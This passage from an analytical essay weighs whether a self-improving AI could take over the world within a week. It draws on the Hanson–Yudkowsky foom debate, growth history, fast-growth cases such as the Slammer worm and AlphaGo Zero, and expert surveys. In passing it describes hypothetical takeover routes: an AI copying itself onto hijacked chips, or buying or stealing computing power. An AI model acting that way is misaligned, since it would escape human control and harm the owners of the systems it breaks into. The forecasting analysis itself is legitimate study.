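Both readings depend on numbers that nobody can check closely. Many of these researchers use a population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their earliest figures that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman started in 10,000 BC partly because older figures rely even more on guesswork.

An error in the size of the early population has little effect on Hanson's ratios. If 20,000 people had been alive two million years ago instead of 10,000, the foraging doubling time would be about 260,000 years instead of 230,000. A bigger problem is that he had only two population estimates for nearly all of that period. Two estimates can't show whether the population grew steadily or in bursts between long flat stretches, and the idea of a foraging mode assumes steady growth.

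The recent end of the series has problems too. De Long multiplied output by a "somewhat arbitrary" factor of four to allow for better products since 1800. One reader, alarmed to learn this, wondered in a mailing-list reply, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, how meaningful such estimates could be over millennia. The reply quotes an earlier draft in which Hanson tried a series without the factor. With that series, the CES fit produced two slow prehistoric modes, with doubling times of 1.4 million and 130,000 years, and a speed-up of only about ten times between them. So even the number of past transitions depends on the series used.

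### Chimpanzees, humans and culture

Yudkowsky's main objection is that Hanson uses the wrong precedent. In their 2011 debate, included in their book, Yudkowsky asked whether the next big change would look more like the Industrial Revolution or the rise of human intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees separated about five million years ago, which he considered too little time for evolution to make major changes to the brain's design. The two species have almost the same brain areas, though some are larger in humans. Yet chimpanzees take no part in the human economy and don't outperform people in any branch of science. Yudkowsky concluded that one or two improvements in mental design can be enough for one kind of mind to far surpass all others.

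Yudkowsky also made an argument about speed. Evolution took millions of years to build up useful "content", such as limbs and venom, and people can now produce new content in hours. Machines might shorten this again. If a computer could do what a brain does a million times faster, a year of thought would take 31 seconds. He said that all the time since Socrates would then pass in about eight hours, though the correct figure is about 21 hours.

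Hanson replied that culture explains human dominance better than brain design does. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary of his position after the debate, he argued that language let people pass on knowledge accurately enough for it to accumulate. Culture brings only small benefits until there is enough of it, so a species that crosses this threshold can pull far ahead without a much better brain. Chimpanzees couldn't copy what humans were doing. They also do badly at simple jobs they seem clever enough to do, and Hanson attributed this to their being undomesticated, like most animals.

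Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) similarly argued in *The cultural niche* that learning from other people was essential to humans' spread across the globe over the last 60,000 years, and that individual intelligence does not explain it. This is good evidence for Hanson's view of what caused human success, but Yudkowsky can accept much of it. If a threshold in culture let one species take over, a threshold in machine learning might let one AI do the same. Hanson answered that rival AI teams could also use fast hardware and copy published knowledge, so the leader would need some further insight that the others lacked. He doubted that many such insights remain, whereas Yudkowsky thought that one or two might be enough.

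Even if Yudkowsky is right to use the rise of humans as the precedent, it does not support a timescale of a week. That rise took millions of years, and Hanson noted that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, but only made their capacity to do so grow faster. In his table, growth sped up about 150 times between the brain-growth and foraging eras, much the same as in later transitions. Yudkowsky's comparison of a million years with an hour gives a ratio of nearly ten billion, but it compares the time needed to produce one new thing, not the growth of a whole population or economy. Dividing the economy's current doubling time by ten billion would give about a twentieth of a second, which nobody has proposed.

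### "Reference class tennis"

The two men were also arguing about method. Forecasters take an outside view when they set aside the details of a case and look at how similar cases turned out, and an inside view when they reason from how the particular case works. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky accepted that outside views can work very well. For example, students who plan to finish an essay ten days early tend to finish one day before the deadline, as they did last time. Psychologists have many such cases, which are much alike and have similar causes.

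Yudkowsky argued that forecasts about self-improving AI have no supply of similar past cases to draw on, so each side picks the set that suits it, a habit he called "reference class tennis". Hanson compared AI with farming and industry, while another writer compared it with religious predictions of a new world, which have supposedly always failed. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the switch from evolution's designs to human ones. He argued that whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the cases they chose. He preferred to reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions would be vague.

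Hanson objected in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length, and that it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the conversation. In a fuller answer, *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he argued that the past transitions provide "a useful if weak data-driven prior", a starting estimate to adjust as other evidence comes in. He did not claim that a law of nature made them alike. He chose humans, farming and industry because each led to a sudden, lasting rise in the growth of the world's overall capacity, as foom would. Dozens of other factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years without causing such a rise. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more new factor, and he wanted a specific reason to expect it to cause one.

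In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Liron Shapira asked what rule tells a forecaster when a trend applies. People know not to predict the effects of a nuclear bomb from the length of past economic transitions because they understand how bombs work. In the comments, Hanson replied that Shapira had rejected Hanson's basis for estimating rates without offering another. I think both points are right. Understanding how a process works should outweigh a loose historical comparison, but at the time of the exchange neither side had a tested account of self-improving AI from which to estimate a rate.

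### How much three transitions can rule out

Hanson's numbers allow a rough calculation if we assume that each speed-up is a random draw from a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With the three CES ratios, the standard 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time is three and a half days to seven weeks. The one-week claim's doubling time of 2.5 hours is far below that range.

With the four ratios from the sum of exponentials, the same method gives a range from nearly 500 years to 2.8 hours. The top of the range would mean a huge slowdown, and the bottom almost reaches the rate the claim needs. Both results come from curves that fit the same history about equally well. Hanson's estimates of when the next transition would come are similarly scattered, from 1963 to 2162.

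The growth record therefore can't rule out a doubling time of hours, and the narrow range of one to two weeks is not very reliable. Researchers at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, likewise found it unclear how much weight to give historical trends, and whether the long acceleration or the recent stagnation is the better guide. The record is stronger evidence of how often growth speeds up and how the change unfolds. Lasting speed-ups of the whole economy are very rare, and the two best-documented ones took centuries or millennia to spread. They also left the first farmers and the first industrialisers with only a modest share of the new economy. A growth mode that doubled output every few weeks or months would fit this history reasonably well, but there is no precedent in it for a single project overtaking the rest of the world in seven days.

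## Things that have grown explosively within hours or days

The one-week claim requires an average doubling time of 2.5 hours. No economy has come close to growing that fast, but several other things have doubled much faster.

| Case | What grew | Doubling time | Total growth | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in a litre of broth | number of cells | about 20 minutes | 12 orders of magnitude in about 13 hours | lack of food |
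| Fermi's nuclear pile, 1942 | number of neutrons | about 2 minutes | about 4 orders in 28 minutes | a control rod |
| The Slammer worm, 2003 | infected computers | 8.5 seconds | nearly 5 orders in about 10 minutes | overloaded networks and a lack of new victims |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | odds of winning at Go | about 70 minutes at first | at least 9 orders in 36 hours | slowing gains, then the end of training |

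### Bacteria, neutrons and a worm

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, divides about every 20 minutes in warm, rich broth. At that rate, one cell would become 10^20 cells in 22 hours. They would weigh about a hundred tonnes and need about forty Olympic swimming pools of broth. But in a one-litre flask, growth stops at around a trillion cells, or about a gram, because food runs short and waste builds up.

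In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Enrico Fermi and his team started the first man-made chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite.

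Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives k for this pile as 1.0006 and the doubling time as two minutes. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, gives the same k for the pile with all neutron absorbers removed, so k may have been slightly lower during the demonstration. Accounts also differ on how long the reaction ran. OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, puts the last movement of the rod at 3:25 p.m., and Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential* puts Fermi's shutdown order at 3:53. Those 28 minutes allow 14 doublings, or growth of about 16,000-fold. An account on the Nuclear Museum website says Fermi stopped the reaction after less than five minutes, which is time for only two doublings. The reaction was tiny in any case, with a power of about half a watt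 according to OSTI.

With k at 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, come out as soon as an atom splits, but about 0.6% come out later, typically after several seconds, as the fragments break down. These delayed neutrons lengthened the average generation to about a tenth of a second and the doubling time to two minutes. Yudkowsky calculates that if the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. A neutron in a graphite pile lasts roughly a thousandth of a second, so a doubling time of about one second seems more likely. In an atomic bomb, where k is around 2 and a generation lasts about ten billionths of a second, the number of neutrons grows by twenty orders of magnitude in less than a millionth of a second.

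Yudkowsky used Fermi's nuclear pile as a simple case of returns on reinvestment. He wrote that he intended no argument by analogy, but he did draw a warning from it. As Fermi's team gradually pulled out the control rod, the neutron count rose and levelled off after each pull, until one more pull made it keep climbing. Fermi knew this would happen because he understood neutrons and uranium, but someone who had only the earlier readings would have expected the count to level off again. The example supports the idea that a self-improving system could cross a threshold without much warning, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of how fast the system would improve afterward.

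Slammer, also called Sapphire, was a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software. Microsoft had released a fix months earlier, but many users had not installed it. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) during the first minute. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

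The worm spread so fast because it was simple. It fitted in a single 404-byte packet, which each infected machine sent to random internet addresses without waiting for a reply. Early on, the average machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second. With about 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, each copy found a victim about every 14 seconds. That gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured one. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for each target to respond and took 37 minutes to double, although it eventually infected more machines.

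*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) described this kind of spread as logistic growth. If x is the number of infected machines and K the number that can be infected, then dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K). Growth is nearly exponential while x is small and stops as x approaches K. Slammer slowed sooner than this equation predicts because its own traffic clogged the networks it needed. Many sites began to block it within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. People's reactions therefore made no difference to how far it spread, even though the worm was far less capable than the people responding to it.

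### Programs that taught themselves to play

AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, improved just as dramatically at the board game Go. Earlier versions started by studying thousands of human games, but according to DeepMind (2017), this one learned only by playing against itself, starting with random moves.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. A neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a large set of numbers, suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search then explores possible continuations 1,600 times for each move and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network then helps the next search find even better moves.

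After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none.

AlphaGo Zero climbed from random play to AlphaGo Lee's level, an Elo rating of 3,739, in 36 hours. If a random player is rated zero, which is generous, AlphaGo Zero's odds of winning improved by more than nine orders of magnitude, or 31 doublings of about 70 minutes each. By this measure, it grew about twice as fast as the one-week claim requires. Nobody can measure odds of billions to one directly, so the figure depends on linking many players of intermediate strength. The gains also slowed. A larger version reached a rating of 5,185 after 40 days of training, adding about 12 doublings at roughly three days each.

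The same approach soon worked for other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. It overtook the best program for shogi, or Japanese chess, in under two hours, and AlphaGo Lee in eight. These times are short partly because DeepMind generated the training games on 5,000 specialised chips, which together do more than two years of one chip's work in four hours.

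DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. People also did the design work, which took much longer than the training. The first version of AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, two years before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues tested two of the design changes they had made to the network since that first version, and found that each added around 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero became much better at Go, but it could not redesign its own network.

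### Copying and gaining ability

The bacteria, neutrons and worm multiplied without getting better at anything. Slammer's code for picking random addresses contained mistakes that limited each copy to part of the internet, and every new copy had the same mistakes. All three could grow extremely fast because they used resources that already existed, so nothing new had to be invented or built. Their growth had to stop when the food, uranium or vulnerable computers ran out.

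An AI could also copy itself, though less easily than Slammer. A one-terabyte model is about 2.5 billion times the size of the worm, and sending one copy over a fast connection of ten gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. The model also needs powerful chips to run on. An AI that started on one such chip and somehow took over a hundred million would have grown by eight orders of magnitude. That could happen within a week if the AI were good enough at breaking into computers, and it would provide a huge amount of extra labour. To grow further, the AI would have to use the chips more efficiently or get more of them built.

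AlphaGo Zero is a closer precedent for self-improvement because it gained ability, but it learned under unusually good conditions. It knew the rules perfectly, could play as many games as its computers allowed, and always found out who had won. Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* describes Go as lacking "the messiness of most real-world problems".

An AI improving itself would have these conditions for some of its work. A computer can time a program to see whether a change made it faster, or check each step of a mathematical proof. Software could therefore improve very quickly where such tests measure what matters. Finding out whether a new training method makes an AI more capable in general is harder, because it requires training and testing a new model. Laboratory experiments and dealings with people also would not speed up just because the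 AI got more chips.

A self-improving AI would start with training methods that people had written, as AlphaGo Zero did, but would then have to keep finding better ones. None of the four cases is evidence about how quickly it could do that. But an AI might be harder to stop than any of them. Yudkowsky notes that uranium bricks do not try to push a control rod back out, whereas an AI short of computing power might try to buy or steal more.

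### Sudden jumps in technology

Technologies may also offer precedents, because people improve them by finding new designs. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how AI Impacts researchers looked for sudden jumps in 38 measures of technology, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings. They measured each jump by extending the past trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and calculating how many years it would have taken to reach the new level. They called a jump a discontinuity if it equaled at least ten years of earlier progress, and large if it equaled more than a hundred. They called a discontinuity robust if it was also clearly outside any plausible reading of the past trend.

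Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Those 11 further doublings would have taken nearly 6,000 years at the old pace. AI Impacts (2015) gives a figure of about 7,000 years on the study's page, which it updated until 2021.

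The researchers found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. Besides nuclear weapons, these include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile. At least one such jump occurred in 32% of the measures. Grace calls this an upper bound, because the researchers deliberately looked for measures that might have jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on LessWrong, looked at 50 technologies and estimated that perhaps four would show such a jump.

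On average, a measure in the study had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 1% per decade. If the same rate applied to AI, a sudden jump in general ability would be unlikely but not absurd. The chance for AI may be lower, because most of the jumps were in individual features of products, such as the size of a ship, and none of the six measures of overall product performance had a large jump. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was one of the ten, and it ran at a loss for years. The study's two measures of AI, chess ratings and errors in recognising images, had no jump worth even ten years of progress, though Grace warns that two cases are not many.

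The 0.1% figure is also hard to apply to a fast-moving field, because it measures jumps in years of earlier progress. If some measure of AI already doubles every year, a jump of twenty orders of magnitude equals only 66 years of progress, which is below the study's threshold for a large jump. On the old trend in explosives, the same jump would equal about 33,000 years. Measured as a multiple, the leap to nuclear weapons was about 2,250-fold, or 3.4 orders of magnitude, by far the biggest of the ten. It came from the Manhattan Project, which took years and cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so the project was large enough that people had reason to notice it.

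A discontinuity can also be the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the measures had a sharp change in their rate of improvement, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, after physicists found a new class of superconductors in 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts began to rise by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

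Some jumps happen when steady progress crosses a threshold. Aircraft got faster and flew further for years, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. The first that did, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI might improve steadily at separate parts of research, then suddenly matter much more once it can do the whole job. Grace thinks people who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted the jump to intercontinental missiles. People who track AI's progress on each part of research might get a similar warning.

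## What AI specialists have estimated about the pace of progress

In 2012, Hanson began tracking progress on the separate parts of AI research by asking people who had worked on them for a long time. He had been an AI researcher himself from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post he updated until 2017, he guessed that the area he knew best had come about 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration.

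He asked other experienced researchers the same question, mostly people he happened to meet at conferences and talks. He wanted them to judge each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because it is easy to define a field in hindsight by whatever went well.

| Year | Who answered, and about what | Progress towards human level in twenty years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few researchers on probability in AI | 5–10% | none |
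| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 5% | none |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | none |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training | less than 1% | – |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 20% | – |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | already past human level | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | less than 1% | faster |
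| 2014 | Timothy Meese, early human vision | 5% | slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 10% | slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden, no particular field | 5% | – |
| 2015 | David Kelley, big data | 5% | faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz, language | 10% | faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault, robotics | 5% | faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | less than 0.5% | – |

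Most answers were 10% or less. The main exception was constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that obey a set of rules, as in drawing up a timetable. Kautz agreed with Faltings that computers had matched people at it twenty years before.

Few respondents saw progress speeding up. The text of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one, but the table below it lists four. All four answered in 2014 or later, and three of them said the acceleration had happened in the previous few years.

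A field that covers 5% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years would need 400 years at that pace to cover all of it, and a field that covers 10% would need 200. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress, and maybe a great many centuries.

These estimates are about how long AI will take to approach human level, not how fast it would improve afterwards. Researchers could take four centuries to build a seed AI that took over in a week, or twenty years to build one that needed a decade to do so.

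Hanson connects the two questions through what he calls the "lumpiness" of progress. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he described foom as the extreme case, in which nearly all the progress arrives at once. If human-level AI were two centuries away on average and could only arrive in one such jump, there would be about a 0.5% chance of it every year, including the next one. He accepted that this would be a good reason to prepare early. But he doubted that AI progress is so lumpy, because most innovation consists of many small improvements, and in every academic field the most-cited papers receive only a small part of all citations. The citation evidence seems fairly weak, since citations show that other researchers found a paper useful but don't measure how much it improved a machine.

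### From 372 years to 36

AI Impacts redid Hanson's calculation and compared the results with answers from its own 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. For each person, its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* divides the years worked in a field by the fraction of the distance to human-level AI covered in that time, then subtracts the years already gone. An answer of "5%" in 2012, after twenty years in a field, implies a total of 400 years. Subtracting those twenty years and the eight from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372, which is also the median for Hanson's whole sample.

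| Sample | Answers | Median time to human level, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | about 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| At least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 years |
| At least 10 years in the field | 38 | 86 years |
| Less than 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years |

The last three rows are subsets of the 2016 survey. Hanson had suggested that his figure was higher because he asked only veterans, and experience does explain some of the gap. But a median of eight answers isn't very reliable, and 142 years is still much less than 372.

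The effect of experience has at least two possible explanations. Newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, or progress may really have been faster in recent years, in which case veterans are averaging a fast decade with several slow ones. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said their field had sped up. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that when AI Impacts repeated the exercise in 2023, the median projection was only 19 years.

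In his 2019 interview, Hanson still expected human-level AI to take a century or more. He trusted veterans because they have seen many kinds of problem and can list the simplifications that made a success like AlphaGo possible. He gave less weight to researchers who directly predict human-level AI in 40 or 50 years, because they give much later dates when asked about jobs instead. Researchers' answers do differ in this way, but Grace and colleagues found that time in the field had no significant effect on direct predictions in 2023, so veterans' experience does not seem to make them expect a longer wait.

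### What the extrapolation leaves out

Extrapolating in a straight line assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue. Computing got much cheaper in the twenty years before Hanson's first survey. If its price halved every two years, a common rule of thumb, a dollar bought about a thousand times as much computing by the end. Another 380 years at that rate would multiply computing per dollar by about 10^57, far past any plausible physical limit. Hanson could reply that progress will slow when computing stops getting cheaper, making the wait even longer. But then human-level AI would need an implausibly large amount of computing, even though a human brain runs on about twenty watts.

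A second problem is that "percent of the way" has no defined unit. Suppose an ability must improve 1,024-fold to reach human level and doubles every two years, so that it gets there in twenty years. After ten years it has improved 32-fold, which is 50% of the way measured in doublings but only 3% measured in absolute terms. Someone who reported 3% and extrapolated in a straight line would predict that human level was still about 320 years away, rather than ten.

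Something like this seems to have happened in language. Cardie estimated progress of 20% in twenty years in 2013, and Kautz estimated 10% in 2016. At those rates, the following decade should have added another 5 or 10%. Instead, language models learned to translate, summarise and answer questions about as well as many educated people. Hanson's post also describes the demonstration that most impressed him in 2012, a program that wrote one-sentence descriptions of short videos. Judges thought 27% of the sentences were true and 8% described something important, which is far worse than current models do.

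Some low estimates have held up better. Robots are still clumsy with unfamiliar objects, and AI systems still often give unreliable explanations of their decisions. Analogical reasoning is harder to judge, because language models can solve many standard puzzles but researchers disagree about how well this ability carries over to new ones.

The method's poor record shows that experienced people can underestimate a field's pace by a factor of ten or more, even a few years ahead. That is a reason for caution about using expert intuition to rule out fast progress. But it does little to support the claim that an AI could become dominant in a week, because AI's improvement in language took about a decade and happened largely in public.

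### What researchers expect after human level

AI Impacts has also asked directly about progress beyond human level, starting from "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues report the answers from the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the last of which had 2,778 respondents.

One survey question was about the argument that a feedback loop, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, would make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct.

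| Event | Within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

These are the medians for 2022 and 2023. The only one that differed in 2016 was the last, which was 50%.

A tenfold speed-up in under five years would be an enormous change, with a year's progress taking about five weeks, but it is still much slower than the one-week claim. Nobody asked the respondents about days or weeks, so the surveys can't show how many of them think a week is likely. The surveys do put an upper limit on the typical view, because someone who gives a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years can't consistently give more than 10% to the first week. Spread evenly over the two years, that 10% would leave about 0.1% for the first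 week, although someone who expects a sudden takeoff would put more of it at the start.

The wording of such questions strongly affects the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and others for the probability that it would exist by certain years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's 34. Combining both groups gave a date of 2047, but the date for automating all occupations was 2116, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, and adds that people optimistic about AI may be overrepresented in the sample.

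Many respondents may also not have thought much about the subject. The survey took about 16 minutes, and only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. This lack of thought might help explain why the medians on explosive progress barely moved between 2016 and 2023, while the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2047. Researchers may also have come to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner without having any reason to change their minds about what would happen after it arrived.

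The expected date has since moved again. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the new date as 2042, based on 1,580 respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

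That omission could affect estimates of speed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI laboratories in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that recursive improvement was possible, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory staff. A survey of mostly academics may therefore understate how fast laboratory staff expect progress to be, though those staff also have commercial reasons to believe in their own work.

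A smaller poll suggests that many researchers don't associate self-improvement with a sudden takeover. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought AI could already carry out recursive self-improvement with little human involvement. Since no AI has taken over the world, those respondents can't believe that this ability always leads to dominance within a week, though they could still think that a stronger form of it would.

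### Forecasters' estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the median panellist's view that AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. On average, the experts also predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The institute originally presented this forecast of panellists' opinions as the probability of the scenario itself, then corrected the wording. Both results concern how far AI will have come by a certain year, so neither provides evidence that a sizeable group expects a rise lasting days or weeks.

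*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gives dates for the steps from automated programming to superintelligence. AI systems become better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligent in December, nine months later. That is about forty times as long as a week. The scenario also starts with a leading AI company that already has an enormous supply of computing power, so its AI doesn't start out unimportant.

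Even forecasters who take such scenarios seriously are unsure how fast recursive self-improvement would be. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this one of the biggest blank spots in its author's thinking. Nobody knows how quickly research would advance with far more AI talent than computing power, so progress might fizzle out or "go vertical". The author thinks that the AI Futures Project has done some of the best work on the question, but that even its members have low confidence in their results.

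### The September 2026 paper

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give one of the most prominent recent estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress "into months or less". "Or less" could mean weeks or days, but they don't say how likely that is.

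Their worked example is slower. They assume that AI systems have taken over all AI research and that hardware stays fixed. Progress then speeds up if the returns parameter, r, is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. This parameter is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. They use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9.

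The averages of those estimates give dA/dt = cA^1.39, where A is the quality of the software, so growth is faster than exponential. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace of software progress, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is a little over ten times as fast as it is today.

At ten times today's pace, software quality doubles about every two weeks. The one-week claim needs a doubling every 2.5 hours, about 130 times faster still. Chan and colleagues stop their calculation at the tenfold pace, but their equation can be extended beyond it. If it held indefinitely, software quality would reach infinity about 19 months after full automation, less than two months after reaching the tenfold pace. The last week before that would begin after roughly 16 doublings, with software already some 80,000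 times as good as at the start, and all twenty orders of magnitude in the one-week claim would fit into that week.

The end of this curve, where something like the one-week claim appears, is also its least believable part. According to the paper, such equations break down in the limit because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits. Researchers have checked models of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year. As with Roodman's curve for world output, the explosive week comes only after a long acceleration, here a year and a half at a developer that had already automated its research.

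The acceleration might not happen. For two of the three research areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1. The calculation also leaves out any shortage of data or computing for experiments, and the authors note that training a leading model can take three months or more. They consider an explosion plausible enough to prepare for urgently, but say that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology in general, because experiments and supply chains take time.

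## How fast AI and AI-assisted AI research are improving

Chan and colleagues' calculation starts from the present pace, with AI software doubling in efficiency about every 4.5 months. Researchers can measure that pace in several ways. They have also begun to measure how much AI systems already speed up building their successors, and some of the most important results came out in November 2026.

### Doubling times of months

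The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports for leading AI systems. METR, a nonprofit, has over a hundred software tasks and pays skilled professionals to do most of them while it times them. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as task length, measured by how long a person takes, increases. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes several times faster.

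How quickly the horizon doubles depends on the tasks and the starting date. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimate from 2024 onward was 89 days. METR has since corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. The company's examples imply a little over three months, because its models went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks two years later, about 7.5 doublings.

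METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached that level by May 2026. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and agents do worse on messy ones. A full evaluation typically takes METR at least one or two weeks, so a one-week explosion could be over before anyone had measured it.

METR also found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. This is only weak evidence about the current trend, because the data end before the most recent speed-up.

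Computing power has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or doubling every five or six months. It later estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling about every ten months. Both estimates are old for this field.

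Estimates of software efficiency vary more. Researchers at Epoch AI found that between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to fourteen months. Progress was faster in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. According to Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, they cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.4 minutes by about April 2026, so training speed doubled about every four and a half months.

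If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency doubles every eight months, effective compute grows nearly 13-fold a year, doubling every 3.3 months. More than half of that growth comes from buying and installing chips, and a seed AI would have to replace that with a much faster source of growth.

Revenue is the measure closest to Hanson's. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. The doubling time fell from about seven months to four. Part of this acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year, now makes up more of the total.

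| What doubles | Source | Doubling time | How many times slower than the one-week claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the one-week claim measures | – | 2.5 hours | 1 |
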